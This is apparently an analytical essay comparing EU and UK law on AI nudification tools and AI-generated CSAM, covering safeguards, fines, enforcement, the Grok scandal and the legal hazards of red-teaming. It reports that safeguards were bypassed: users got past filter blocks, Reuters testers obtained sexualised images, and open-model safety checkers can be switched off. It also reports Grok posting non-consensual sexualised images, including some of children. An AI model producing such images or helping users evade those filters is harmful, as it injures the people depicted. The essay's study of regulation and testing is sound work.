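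The Regulation does not define "identifiable". In EU data-protection law, the word covers anyone who can be identified directly or indirectly, including by combining several pieces of information. On that reading, a nude would count even if only the woman's friends could recognise her, and a name in the caption might be enough even if the likeness was poor. On a narrower reading, only the picture would matter. A provider's software can compare a face with those of celebrities, but it cannot determine whether a stranger's friends would recognise her. The provider's safest assumption is therefore that every uploaded photograph shows an identifiable person.

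Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, and detecting abusive users. The provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around these measures. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nudes of real people, but users can get past these blocks. If people openly discuss a filter's failure online, the company will find it hard to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

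The wording is open to dispute because Article 5 refers to measures that "reliably prevent" the output, while under the recital it is enough to reduce its likelihood sufficiently. If Article 5 requires blocking every such output, nearly every capable image generator would be in breach, since no current filter can do that. The recital's standard is more workable and fits the word "reasonable", but someone will have to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

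### Users, fines and enforcement

The test for deployers is narrower, because a deployer breaks the bans only by using a system in order to generate the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly guarded image generator for shoe advertisements does not break them, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident. If an employee gets round a good filter to make a nude image of a colleague, the strength of the filter is no defence.

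The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The ban on use therefore probably doesn't cover a schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, although the app's provider is covered. Whether he has committed a crime depends on national law. The EU's 2024 directive requires states to punish him only if he makes the image accessible to the public and serious harm is likely. In England, just making an intimate image of another adult without consent is a crime.

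Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for larger companies but the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises, which make up most EU companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification app with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, while a group with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million. The lower limit protects honest start-ups from ruin, but it also applies to small companies whose whole business is the banned product. A profitable app could treat €140,000 as a business cost, so an order to withdraw the product is a more serious threat to such companies than the fine.

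National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is responsible and has more than 40 new posts for its AI work. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and those embedded in the largest platforms and search engines. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta, under the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

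App stores and search engines matter because many providers are beyond regulators' reach. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site. For 22, the researchers found "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. The figure of 50 is therefore more a measure of exposure than of finished images, but the gateway pages show how little effort it takes to make one. Someone who runs such a page may not be providing an AI system, so Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateways too. They also observe that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore.

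### The British offences

The British Parliament wrote a narrower rule with a harsher penalty of up to five years in prison. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a model's weights or a small add-on file that enables a model to reproduce one child's face. The offence uses the existing definitions of indecent and prohibited images, so its trigger is appearance-based and applies even if no real child is involved.

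This offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model or tool for, regardless of its safeguards. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and describes the targets as offenders who optimise ordinary models, for example by training them on abuse images, and sell the results. The section contains no exemption for developers as such. They are safe because they did not make their models for this use. That clearly protects the developer of a general image generator, but it less clearly protects a company that tunes a model to produce pornography with very young-looking characters and knows what its customers want.

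Once prosecutors have shown that a file is a generator of this kind, someone accused of possessing or supplying it must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who received it unasked has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The operator of a website that stores models for its users commits no offence while unaware of a generator, but must remove it promptly on finding out. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence are also guilty.

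Section 72 does not cover tools for undressing adults, but a separate offence in the same Act deals with nudification tools. The government said in December 2025 that it would ban creating and supplying them. In July 2026, section 72 still had no start date.

### Three tools under both laws

The two approaches give different answers for three common kinds of tool:

| Tool | EU bans | UK section 72 |
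|---|---|---|
| General-purpose image model | Lawful with adequate safeguards | Not covered, because nobody made it for abuse images |
| Open model fine-tuned to make CSAM | Banned from the market and from service | Crime to make, possess or supply |
| App for undressing adults | Banned unless it secures consent | Not covered, left to the nudification offence |

The EU rule constrains general-purpose models more than section 72 does. A company that releases a powerful generator with no filter risks a fine in Europe but commits no offence under section 72, however predictable the results. When few victims sue, economists recommend a similar fine for lacking a filter. The EU rule also risks over-blocking, because an authority can penalise a company for a missing safeguard, but an artist whose request is wrongly refused has no claim under these provisions.

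The British rule is stronger against fine-tuned models because it covers possession. Police who find such a model on a suspect's laptop can charge him without showing that he shared it or made an image with it. The EU ban covers supply and use but not possession. That may change. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) reports that EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in June on criminal rules that address AI systems designed or adapted to produce CSAM. The agreement still needs formal adoption, and member states would then have to write it into national law.

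AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German organisation that studies automated systems, argued during the negotiations that developers of open models who take appropriate precautions should not be held responsible for misuse by others. According to Köver, the final rules take account of this concern by making anyone who removes an open model's safeguards responsible for the modified system. The EU also says that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the model, which helps developers who cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

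But the original developer is safe only if removing the safeguards takes a "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of images would surely qualify, but switching off a separate safety checker might not, since for some models that means changing only a line or two of code. If it does not qualify, a developer who relies on such a checker has released a system without adequate safeguards, and would need something more durable, such as leaving sexual images out of the training data. How much the ban affects open models will probably depend mainly on how this phrase is interpreted.

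### The Grok episode

In early 2026, Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, caused the largest public scandal over sexual deepfakes so far. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok, and users began replying to women's photographs with requests to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the edited pictures, some of which showed children, in the same conversations, where the women and their followers could see them.

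The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on about 100 pictures in the sample, so it could easily be off by a fifth. The group also counted people in swimwear and underwear, and could not tell how many had consented. *The New York Times* counted more cautiously and arrived at about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Despite these uncertainties, both counts suggest that Grok produced sexualised images on a scale that no group of people with editing software could match.

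On 9 January, X limited image generation through its Grok account to paying subscribers, though people could still use the separate Grok app. This made users easier to trace but did not stop the abuse, and critics said X was now charging for the abuse. On 14 January, X announced it would block everyone from using the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and would block users from generating such images where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised pictures of colleagues, even when they told it that the person pictured had not agreed.

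Authorities relied on a wide range of laws:

- Platform duties: Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Both concerned whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content.
- Data protection: the British and Irish authorities opened inquiries in February into the use of people's personal data. Here it matters that the person is identifiable, and nobody has to show nudity.
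- Sexual-image laws: California's attorney general sent xAI a letter in January demanding that it stop producing CSAM and non-consensual intimate images.
- Product liability: the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of herself, arguing that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed. xAI responded with a suit in Texas, where it said its terms of service required her to bring any claim.

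Indonesia and Malaysia took the blunter step of blocking Grok, and restored access after the company promised safeguards. A Dutch court ruled in March on a claim by Offlimits, an organisation that fights online abuse. It ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. The order shows that a court could already act against a tool under general law, without a special ban. X introduced its own restrictions within about three weeks of the first complaints, before any of the investigations could have finished, so publicity and the threat of blocking probably had more initial effect than any particular trigger.

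The episode also helped produce the new European ban, which Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* describes as following worldwide outrage over Grok. Yet the ban would have missed many of the pictures that caused the outrage. A realistic image of a woman in an opaque bikini exposes none of the listed intimate parts, so a provider may let users make one without her consent. A picture in transparent clothing is more likely to fall under the ban. The drafters had a reason to limit the ban this way, since online shops use the same technique to show customers how clothes will look on them. But the women in the pictures complained that strangers had undressed them in public, and a bikini picture does that too. Data-protection law may protect them better here, because it does not depend on how much skin the picture shows.

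### Checking a model without breaking the law

A provider that has to show that its safeguards work needs to attack them, which is known as red-teaming. This is simple enough for nudes of adults, because staff can consent to the use of their own photographs. Testing for CSAM is a serious problem because, if a tester asks a model for an abuse image and the safeguards fail, the tester may have committed a crime by making the image, and the company may commit another by keeping it as evidence.

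The AI Act generally does not apply to testing before a system's release. The new CSAM ban also exempts people who acted with a legal right recognised by national law, and the European Union gives red-teaming and evaluation for compliance as an example. A tester in a country whose criminal code has no such defence therefore gets little protection from this exception. A company may need separate legal advice for each country where its testers work.

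In Britain, the 2026 Act lets a minister authorise chosen organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing what the models can do. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it named AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The power is useful only once the minister issues permissions, which must cover the images as well as the tools. A developer with an ordinary model does not possess a prohibited generator, but each realistic abuse image the model produces in a test is a pseudo-photograph, which is a crime to make. Section 72 provides defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but not for a company checking its product.

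American developers have much less to rely on. Federal CSAM law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That defence suits someone who finds a picture by accident, not a team that deliberately produces hundreds. The right to keep obscene material at home does not extend to a company's office. The First Amendment protects non-obscene pictures of invented children, so some test images would be lawful, but a tester cannot know in advance whether an image will be obscene or resemble a real child. Prosecutors may have little interest in charging a safety team, but few company lawyers would rely on that.

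Developers can test some safeguards without trying to generate abuse images. They can check whether a filter rejects a forbidden prompt without sending it to the generator. They can also measure separately whether a model draws realistic children and nude adults, since a model that does both can probably combine them. These tests can show that a danger exists, but they don't measure how often the model produces abuse images when a prompt gets past the filter. That rate is close to what European authorities need to know to judge whether the safeguards "demonstrably" work. An American company selling an image generator in Europe may therefore have to prove that it has prevented an output it cannot safely try to produce in the United States.

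An offender could abuse a testing defence by calling his collection research. The British approach reduces that risk by letting a minister choose the testers in advance, but it is slower and favours established organisations over independent researchers, who are often the first to find a fault. A legislature could admit more testers by requiring them to register, keep logs, use secure computers, delete the images and report any picture that seems to show a real child.
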